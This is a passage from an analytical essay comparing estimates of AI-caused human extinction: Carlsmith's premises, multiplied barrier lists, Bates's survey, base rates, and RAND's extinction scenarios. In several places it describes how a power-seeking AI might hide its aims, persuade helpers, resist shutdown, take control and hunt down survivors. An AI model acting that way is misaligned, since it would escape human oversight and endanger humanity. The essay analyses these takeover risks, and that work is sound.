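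The joint estimate depends heavily on which group's probability of extinction one uses. With Hanania's two later factors held at 60% each, a first factor of 10% gives 3.6%, the tournament experts' 3% gives 1.1%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 0.14%, or about one chance in 730. These results assume that the later factors stay the same whoever supplies the first one, and they may not. Some forecasters give a low figure because they expect society to respond to early disasters. If extinction threatened anyway, that response would have failed, and these forecasters would have less reason than Hanania to think that further effort would succeed.

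## Low estimates reached by multiplying steps

Several writers have reached low estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that lead to it, or the barriers that would all have to fail, and multiplying their probabilities. People have to build very powerful systems, those systems have to pursue the wrong goals, and everyone who might stop them has to fail. If five such steps are independent and each has an even chance, all five happen about 3% of the time, so a person can find every step plausible and still put the chance of catastrophe at only a few per cent. If each step has an 80% chance, the result is still only about 33%.

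### Carlsmith's six premises

The most often copied model comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that accurately represents what power over people would make possible. Carlsmith divides the argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

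| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power harmfully, doing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
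| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. It is not an estimate of the probability of extinction, because the last two premises would also be true if people survived but had no power over their future.

The third and fifth premises lower the estimate most. On the third, Carlsmith worries that developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But he thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from the end of human control. A disaster of that size might also prompt people to act.

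Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the 5%. Low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He published no new figures for the premises, but small changes would have been enough to produce that increase. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the result to 10.4%. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and act, and someone who now takes the first two premises for granted gets 9.9% from Carlsmith's original figures for the other four. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reached 0.4% using similar steps, so agreeing on the steps does little to make people agree on the probability.

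### Objections and barriers

Hanania lists eight of the sceptics' objections and argues that the pessimists are wrong if even one of them is right.

| Objection | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is fairly trivial | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
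| AI will be benevolent, because reason and morality are connected | 10% |
| Very powerful AI will find it useful to bargain with people and keep them around | 10% |
| Very powerful AI systems will check and balance one another | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
| "Intelligence" is a mistaken idea, and there are only separate abilities | 35% |

The chance that all eight objections are false is 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 12%. Hanania thinks each objection is more likely false than true, yet he is 88% confident that the pessimists are wrong. He is right that refuting one objection leaves most of his case intact. If somebody proved that AI research will not stagnate, that chance would rise only from 12% to 19%.

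The calculation assumes that any one true objection removes the whole danger, but some might only reduce it. Diminishing returns to intelligence could slow an AI takeover without preventing it, and AI systems that check one another could still harm people in the process. If each objection, when true, prevented catastrophe four times out of five, the result would rise from 12% to 20%.

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gets a much lower figure from only five barriers. He gives a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that roughly today's training methods would keep such agents from turning on humanity. If those methods fail, he gives better ones a 70% chance of working. If they fail too, he sees a 60% chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down, much as the Chernobyl disaster turned countries against nuclear power.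 Finally, he gives a 20% chance that AI would be unable to kill or disempower everyone. The chance that all five barriers fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

The 2.6% figure covers only AI that acts against its makers' intentions. He sees perhaps an 8% chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as people using it for that purpose. The 2.6% is therefore about a quarter of the total risk he sees from AI.

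Two of his barriers, the better methods and the shutdown, are things people would do to prevent a catastrophe. Without them, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 21.6%. His numbers therefore imply a 19% chance that misaligned AI would have killed or disempowered everyone but people's efforts prevent it. Additional work could remove at most the remaining 2.6 points. Using the 2.6% as the first factor in a three-part estimate, and then multiplying it by the chance that alignment research succeeds, would count the same research twice.

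### How Robins went from 2.76% to 17.42%

The longest list comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts his own p(doom) at around 50%. He collected eleven claims, each a possible reason not to expect doom. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, assigned probabilities to them in June 2025 and revised them a year later. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains the changes. The table leaves out the eleventh claim, that predicting doom is bad reasoning, because Robins gave it no number, and combines the fifth and sixth, as he did. "AGI" here means AI that can outperform people at all significant mental tasks.

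| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not coming by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will notice a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
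| Aligning superintelligent AI is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Once that is solved, there will be peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Doom, from these claims** | **30.6%** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |
| **Doom, after adjustment** | **2.76%** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

The later post gives 3.38% as the original estimate, but the original post had 2.76% in its title when first published. Soon after publishing it, Robins read a paper by Anthropic about AI agents that behaved in misaligned ways. He says in Shapira's interview, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, that the paper led him to cut the chance that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That halved the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe, so on 23 June he raised the post's estimate to 3.38% and changed its title. By the end of the interview he had raised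 his estimate again, to 8%.

Robins's totals fit a tree with two routes to doom, rather than a simple product of the claims. In his August 2026 estimate of 42.2%, 32.9 points come from misaligned AI that nobody stops. The other 9.3 points come from futures where AI does not turn on people but peace fails anyway, for instance because a tyrant controls the AI. Multiplying a single chain of steps would have left out the second route.

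The two versions differ most in the last line. In 2025 Robins thought the figure from the claims was too high, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors". He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. Their product, 0.09, reduced 37.5% to 3.38%. It would have reduced even a 100% probability of doom to 9%.

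Robins also multiplied the probability by his Bayes factors, when he should have multiplied the odds. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 and converting back to a probability gives 5.1%, about 1.5 times his 3.38%.

In 2026 he dropped two of the three factors. He now thinks he was naive to treat the calm of developers and officials as evidence of safety, since people can overlook a risk or decide to take it. They are also less calm now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace development. He also rejects the factor for failed prophecies, partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction.

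Robins still took the superforecasters into account, but he now averaged their forecast with his own. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave that figure a weight of 60% and his own 42.22% a weight of 40%, which produces 17.42%. His old factor of 0.2 was equivalent to giving a forecast of zero a weight of 80%.

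Nearly all of the increase comes from the change in how he combined his own view with other people's, and little of it from a year of rapid AI progress and serious incidents. Applying the old factors to his new 42.22% would have given 3.8%, while applying the new weights to his old 37.5% would have given 15.5%.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Hanania admits that his objections overlap. The claim that AI seeks power only if programmed to may just be one way for alignment to be trivial, and the claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is close to the claim that intelligence is a mistaken idea. An objection wholly contained in another should not be in the product. Dropping the power-seeking objection raises his 12% to 16%. Dropping the diminishing-returns objection as well raises it to about 22%, and his final estimate from 4% to about 8%. That may go too far, because similar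 objections can still be distinct, but a sensible reader who shares all his opinions about AI could land anywhere in these ranges.

He replies that there are more ways to split arguments than to combine them, and that listing every way of solving alignment would make the pessimists' case look worse. But listing them should not have that effect. Suppose there are three independent and equally likely ways for alignment to turn out trivial. For the total chance that it is trivial to stay at 30%, each must have a chance of about 11%. Somebody who considers them one at a time may well give each 20%, which raises the total to 49% and lowers Hanania's 12% to 9%. This person has become more confident because the list is longer, without learning anything new about alignment.

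Listing steps towards doom can distort the answer for the same reason, so Carlsmith tried a shorter version of his argument. Its three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again give about 5%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent after a long time spent thinking in terms of the original six premises. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias. A better check would be to give each version to people who had not seen the other.

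### Steps with a common cause

Five steps at 50% come to 3% only if they are independent. They may instead all depend on how hard advanced AI is to make safe, like the parts of the estimate in the earlier example of easy and hard cases. Say there is an even chance that the world is hard, so that each step goes wrong with a probability of 80%, or easy, so that the probability is 20%. Considered alone, each step still has a 50% chance. The chance of all five is now

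½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 16%,

about five times as high.

The extra risk arises because each failure makes it more likely that the world is a hard one. If the first step goes wrong, the world is probably hard, and the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 68%. If every earlier step has gone wrong, the chances for the third, fourth and fifth are 76%, 79% and 80%.

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both say that their probabilities assume the earlier steps have happened, which is correct but hard to do consistently. Bentham's Bulldog gives today's training methods a 70% chance of working, then gives better methods the same 70% if today's fail. But if today's methods fail, alignment is probably difficult. If the second 70% were 40%, his total would double to 5.2%. Systems that are still misaligned after both methods fail might also be good at hiding their faults, which would make a near miss,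 and therefore a shutdown, less likely. Lowering the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40% as well would bring the total to 7.8%, three times his estimate.

The same conditions can also make one step more likely to fail and another less likely. If misaligned systems misbehave openly and early, for example, alignment is more likely to fail at first, but people are also more likely to respond. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of failing overall. In half of possible worlds, the first has an 80% chance of failing and the second 20%, and in the other half these are reversed. The chance that both fail is 16%, less than the 25% for independent steps. Robins's revision contains something like this, since he raised his estimate of the chance that people will stop a misaligned AGI, from 20% to 30%, because the incidents of the past year had alarmed companies and governments without being catastrophic.

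A low product could therefore be too low or too high. For most of these models, I think allowing for dependence would raise the estimate, because unknown difficulty affects nearly every barrier on these lists, while the helpful effect of early failures works mainly through one or two. Shapira, who wrote the list that Robins used, warns in the interview that his claims aren't independent enough to multiply rigorously.

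### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the whole procedure, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He argues that by dividing an event into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, a person can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination that he won the next year. Silver reached that figure by listing six stages that Trump would have to survive and giving him a 50% chance at each.

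Carlsmith accepts that the danger is real and describes three ways it can arise. One is failing to update on earlier steps, as in the example of the hard and easy worlds. A candidate who has passed three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of passing the fourth is now above 50%.

Another reason these estimates can be too low is reluctance to give any step a very high probability. Six steps that each deserve 95% have a joint probability of 74%. A cautious person who gives each step only 80% gets 26%, and each further step makes the estimate too low by a larger factor.

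The conclusion can also be true when one of the premises is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires. A system that lacks one of the properties he lists might still seek power. He therefore describes his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises. His estimate also excludes catastrophes after 2070 and those caused by people misusing AI. But the 5% is a lower bound only if his probabilities for the premises are right, and Garfinkel could accept the same point about his 0.4%.

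Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, argues that it is survival that needs a long run of successes. Researchers must solve the technical problem, companies must use the solution correctly, and nobody careless must build powerful AI first. Failure at any of these points is enough for doom. If survival needs four successes, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of survival is 24% and the probability of doom is 76%.

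Both kinds of calculation are valid arithmetic. A list of requirements for doom is also a list of ways to survive, because the catastrophe is prevented if any requirement fails, and the reverse is true of a list of requirements for survival. The two calculations should therefore give the same answer. If one person's numbers give 5% one way and 76% the other, some of those numbers must be wrong. People tend to give moderate probabilities to whatever steps they are shown, so multiplying them makes the outcome look unlikely, whether it is doom or survival.

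Carlsmith's main reply is that the alternatives also have faults. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many conditions it requires, and some events do require many. He also doubts detailed visions of the future in general, because he thinks they usually turn out wrong in ways their proponents never considered. That doubt would be a reason for a low estimate even without multiplying steps.

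Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* provides some evidence of how much multiplying steps lowers people's estimates. Bates asked 42 people from the online community concerned with AI risk questions based on Carlsmith's six steps, telling them to assume that somebody invents AGI and setting no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. When asked for that chance directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

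The stepwise figures were lower by a fifth to a quarter, and part of that gap may come from the averaging. If one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The survey was small, and people who answer both kinds of question on one form may try to make their answers agree. Even so, the results suggest that splitting the question into steps can't by itself explain why some people say 5% and others are nearly certain of doom.

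### A probable risk and an average risk

Bates nevertheless reports a best estimate of 1.6% from the same survey. Bates entered the essay in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates claims that people who multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps misjudge what their uncertainty implies, an argument that has little to do with AI itself.

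The essay uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to explain why nobody has found alien civilisations. Each step is given the range of numbers that people consider possible instead of a single number. A computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values to get one possible risk, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution. About a third of the simulated risks were below 1%, more than half were below 3%, and about 8% were above 35%.

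Most values are low because one improbable step is enough to make the product low. For example, suppose a catastrophe has three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Steps with a true probability of 90% | Share of possible worlds | Risk of catastrophe in such a world |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
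| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of these worlds, so we may well live in a safe one. Yet the mean risk is 12.5%, and most of that comes from the one world in eight where everything is dangerous. Such rare, high-risk worlds pull the mean far above the median, the middle value, which describes a typical world.

Somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean risk. If 800 planets were in the position described by the table, 100 of them would face a risk of 72.9%, and about 73 of those would be lost. Another 300 would face a risk of 8.1%, and about 24 of those would be lost, along with about three of the remaining 400. Altogether 100 of the 800 would be lost, so the mean risk is 12.5%, and an insurer that based its premiums on the typical planet's risk would charge too little to cover its losses.

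The headline figure of 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, not an ordinary mean or a median. To calculate one, a statistician converts each of n probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. In the three-step example this gives 3.2%, about a quarter of the true chance of catastrophe. The ordinary mean of the essay's simulated risks was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure.

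People have good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds to combine several experts' opinions. If three experts put a risk at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean is 3.7%, which depends almost entirely on the first estimate. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, and it gives as much weight to the lowest estimate as to the highest. Some statisticians and forecasters think the geometric mean is a sensible default when the experts are equally well informed.

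The essay describes its spread of results as worlds that we might live in, not as different opinions, so the chance of catastrophe across them is the ordinary mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a gambler has a 1% or a 49% chance of winning a bet. Over many rounds the gambler wins 25% of the time. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down profitable bets. Critics of the essay raised this kind of objection, and I think they are right for any decision about what to spend or risk.

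The spread also comes from disagreement among 42 people, which makes it harder to interpret. If one person says that alignment is easy and another says that it is hard, drawing from their answers does represent uncertainty about a fact. But the simulation can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about everything else, which produces forecasts that nobody holds. The 9.7% is also questionable, because independent draws from the raw answers should have given a mean close to the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. The simulation presumably processed the answers in some way first.

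Bates considers any single average misleading and would rather readers look at the whole distribution. This is good advice for planning research. If most of the danger lies in worlds where alignment is hard, finding out whether it is hard is very valuable, and Bates recommends spending much more on that question. Bates also considers a 1.6% risk still serious, since a person asked to donate bone marrow to a stranger would think hard before accepting a 1.6% chance of dying.

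Robins's estimate also depends on the choice of average. He combined 0.88% and 42.22% in an ordinary mean, weighted 60% and 40%, and got 17.42%, but he notes that he could have averaged them logarithmically. Applying the same weights to the logarithms of the odds gives 4.9%. Either method is defensible because he was combining his own opinion with other people's. If Hanania's two later factors stay at 60% each, the joint estimate is 6.3% with the first method and 1.8% with the second.

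## Base rates and the difficulty of killing everyone

Some people reach a low probability of extinction without listing the steps that would lead to it. They take as their starting estimate a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened. Others argue that killing everyone would be physically difficult, because about eight billion people live in almost every environment on Earth, and a disaster could kill nearly all of them and still leave enough to continue the species. Both arguments count mainly against extinction, and much less against the possibility that AI takes control and leaves people alive.

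### What past cases suggest

There is no record of what happens to people after they build superhuman AI, so Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes to which such an AI might loosely belong. For extinction, he looks at species that died out after a more capable species appeared, other threats that people think could end humanity, earlier inventions that might have looked dangerous enough to do so, harm from AI systems so far, and consumer products with serious defects.

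He starts with equal weights, then lowers the weight of estimates that largely duplicate each other and raises the weight of classes he finds convincing. He ends up giving the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by the other extinction threats. Depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His fifty-year figures start when superhuman AI appears, so reading them as forecasts for 2070 assumes that it appeared around 2020. A later arrival leaves less time before 2070 and should lower the figures somewhat.

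The range is so wide partly because a single reference class can produce very different estimates. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction for humans facing a more capable newcomer. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no case in which one of them drove another species to extinction. If he averages over all eight species of great ape, the figure falls to 6.25%, and if he averages over about 450 species of primate, it falls to 0.11%. Humans also took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so he has to guess how much of that damage a fast-thinking AI could do in a few decades.

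Earlier inventions raise a similar problem. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, his formula puts the chance for the next one at

1 / (2*n* + 2).

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures imply either nine broad categories of threatening invention or 81 individual inventions. The formula gives a 5% chance of extinction for the first count and 0.6% for the second. With no past inventions to count, it gives 50%. He thinks these results are perhaps best treated as an upper limit, because they ignore all other evidence, including how long humans have survived. Humanity's survival of past inventions also rules out very little. Even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all of them.

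A commenter on an online forum gives a much lower estimate, starting from the lifespan of mammal species. A typical species lasts about a million years, which implies about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. The commenter thinks humans are far more resilient than other mammals, partly because they live all over the globe, and guesses 1 in 10 million for them.

The table compares these estimates. Freitas-Groff's estimates are his ordinary weighted averages, with time counted from the arrival of superhuman AI. The mammal figures cover extinction from any cause, and their fifty-year values are calculated by assuming that the risk stays constant.

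| Reference class | Ten years | Fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, adjusted for human resilience | 0.00001% | 0.00005% |
| Mammal species | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.6% | 3.9% |

Over ten years, the highest estimate is more than 300,000 times the lowest. Two rows deserve little attention. Freitas-Groff considers the row for existing AI systems uninformative, because too few incidents have killed anyone for him to extrapolate sensibly to eight billion deaths. The row for product defects includes car recalls and withdrawn medicines, which have little in common with an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Without those two rows, the choice is mostly between treating AI as another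 natural hazard, which gives a few thousandths of a per cent, and treating it as a rival species or a dangerous invention, which gives several per cent.

Freitas-Groff's 0.03% and 4% come from the same reference classes. The 4% is an ordinary average, and the 0.03% is a geometric mean of odds, the kind of average that gave Bates a low headline figure. Giving equal weight to the fifty-year figures for a more capable species and for other extinction threats produces an ordinary average of about 3.3% and a geometric mean of 0.2%. If the uncertainty is about whether AI would behave like a rival species or like an asteroid, the ordinary average is again the right one, but almost all of it comes from the species figure.

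### When nothing in the past is similar enough

Freitas-Groff expects the class of other extinction threats to give too low an estimate for AI, because a superhuman AI might look for survivors and an asteroid doesn't. The mammal figure has the same weakness. The commenter argues that mammals usually die out because of climate change or competition from other species, and that neither is likely to cause human extinction. But people worried about AI fear competition from something more capable than humans. The record contains no such competitor for modern humans, so it can't show that they would survive one.

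More careful work on natural hazards doesn't help much here. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The estimate is based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, and it is close to the unadjusted mammal figure. The paper also reports a warning from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that the estimate ignores how such threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Selection is also a problem, since people can study the record only if their ancestors survived.

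The comparison with species can also mislead, because greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also get to design AI, an influence that mammoths never had over humans.

This might suggest that no base rate is useful. Some sceptics also treat the lack of a precedent as a reason to discount the danger. One of them, Fearon, asks how anybody can define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) correctly replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, but this gives no reason to think the threat is probable.

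Freitas-Groff answers that a prior, the probability someone assigns before considering the particular evidence, is only a starting point. He cites research which found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. He also considers the complaint that this becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the comparison it prefers. Even then, he says, people can see which comparison they need for a high or low estimate. To get a high one, they have to rely on what humans did to other animals.

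The estimate someone reaches from the evidence still depends on their prior. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 raises a prior of 4% to 29%, a prior of 0.03% to 0.3%, and a prior of one in ten million to one in a million. Raising the last of these priors to 1% would take a Bayes factor of about 100,000. The commenter is open to a much higher estimate, but would first want to see something like an AI catastrophe that kills a million people in a year, or a quantitative model with inputs based on real data. AI might cause extinction without such a warning, so a prior that low comes close to deciding the question in advance.

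### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

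The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether pathogens present a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. People would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach every isolated group. The team found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but that deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases could. In the report, the team calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but says AI's role in bringing it about is unclear.

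According to Vermeer, an AI could succeed in any of these scenarios only if it had the goal of causing extinction, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. He thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that killing everyone would be very hard, but he doesn't rule it out.

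RAND gives no probability, and its four requirements are a poor basis for calculating one because they have a common cause, like the steps in the earlier models. A system capable enough to run factories without people would probably also be good at persuasion. It seems significant that a team of sceptics tried to disprove their hypothesis that no such scenario exists and could not exclude two of the three scenarios. The study is better evidence that extinction is possible than that it is likely.

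Killing the last survivors is the hardest part of causing extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Something would have to kill more than 99% of those 800,000 to bring the population below 5,000, the threshold in some forecasting questions. The survivors would include many of the most isolated and best prepared people, so a second disaster of the same kind might do them little harm.

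### An adversary that keeps trying

Persistence would make an attacker much more likely to kill everyone. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there are 100 isolated communities, any one of which could restore the species, and that a disaster has a 95% chance of destroying each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If an attacker instead makes three separate attempts on each community, with the same 95% chance each time, a community has only a 0.0125% chance of surviving all three, and the chance that none of the 100 survives is about 99%. This overstates the attacker's chances, since it assumes that survivors learn nothing between attempts. But it shows why the record of natural disasters, which strike and then stop, is a poor guide to the danger from an opponent that keeps attacking.

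*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, records one speaker's view that an AI couldn't outlast the society it destroyed. The speaker argues that present and near-future systems can't maintain themselves, and expects superintelligence to arrive before they can. If such a system brought down civilisation, it would lose its electricity and repairs and stop working, while some humans would survive.

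This argument is good for a sudden attack in the near future but weaker over a century, because a system able to plan human extinction could presumably also see that it needed people, and wait until it had robots to replace them. According to the RAND report, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Someone who expects those robots within twenty years has little reason to be reassured by AI's present dependence on technicians.

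The Existential Risk Observatory objects more broadly in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND studied the wrong sequence, because anyone seizing power rarely needs to kill the whole population. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

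A reader commenting under the piece complained that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. The Observatory is still right that extinction doesn't have to happen all at once. But its example also shows that people can lose control without dying out. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation. Control allowed the occupiers to kill, but those they murdered, above all the country's Jews, died because the occupiers wanted them dead. The argument therefore shows that extinction would be much easier to carry out after a takeover, but not that an AI would want it.

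An AI might cause human extinction without having that as its objective. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the possibility that an AI indifferent to human survival could alter the environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and that people would die out as a result. RAND's requirement that an AI must have the objective of causing extinction holds for the scenarios it studied, but not obviously for this one. Humans have destroyed other species mostly by hunting them or taking over their land, without setting out to exterminate them. Still, an AI would have to escape human control before it could change the planet so drastically against people's wishes.

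Extinction could also come long after a disaster that many people survived. The Sociable quotes the RAND report's warning that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If the survivors faced a constant 0.1% chance of dying out each year, they would have about a 10% chance of doing so within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. Recovery would presumably lower the annual risk, so the thousand-year figure is probably too high. A forecast of extinction by 2100 would leave out most of these delayed extinctions, while an estimate with no deadline, such as Hanania's, should include them.

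The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports a hypothesis from the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a single decisive catastrophe. But her hypothesis supports an estimate of collapse more directly than one of extinction, because scattered people could survive the collapse of their institutions.

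### The share of takeovers that end in extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need separate evidence. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why nobody stopped the process in time and why no dispersed group survived or adapted. Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster, to people who were still well fed, if they handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back.

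The paper gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but Freitas-Groff's base rates allow a rough comparison. Besides extinction, he estimates the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would come to control, using reference classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. His ordinary average for the first fifty years is 16%, about four times his ordinary average for extinction. His geometric mean for the same period is 26%, which looks like a mistake because it is far above his geometric means for the first ten years (0.8%) and for AI's eventual share (3%).

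That comparison is loose, because an expected share of 16% could mean that AI is certain to take about a sixth of everything or that it has a 16% chance of taking everything. If the second reading is roughly right, and extinction happens only after a takeover, about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction within the period. The 2022 forecasting tournament also produced a one-in-four ratio, but the match is a coincidence, because that ratio compared extinction with mass killing rather than takeover.

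The physical difficulty of killing everyone lowers the probability of extinction by an amount that depends on how likely an AI takeover is, so it can't justify a fixed discount. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI permanently takes control, a 30% chance that humanity dies out if it does, and a 0.5% chance that AI causes extinction if it doesn't. The total is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.005, or 6.4%. If someone divides the 0.5% by ten because of RAND's work, the total only falls to about 6%. For a person who gives a takeover just a 1% chance, the same change lowers the total from about 0.8% to 0.35%. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore most reassuring to people who already think a takeover is unlikely. To be similarly reassured, others would need a reason to believe that an AI in control would let people live.

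The distinction between takeover and extinction also affects how someone should respond to new evidence. If an AI system escaped its developers and resisted shutdown, that would raise the chance of a takeover, and it would raise the chance of extinction only because some takeovers would end in extinction. Using Freitas-Groff's rough ratio of one extinction to every four takeovers, evidence that raises the chance of takeover from 10% to 20% raises the chance of extinction from 2.5% to 5%. Robots that could run power stations and repair data centres without human help would be evidence for a higher ratio, because an AI would have one less reason to keep people alive.

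If Hanania's 12% is the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and extinction makes up a quarter of it, the probability of extinction alone is 3%. His joint estimate then falls from 4.3% to 1.1%. He could accept 1.1% for preventable extinction and keep 4.3% for preventable extinction or disempowerment without changing his views about AI.

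## Whether an extinction from AI could be prevented

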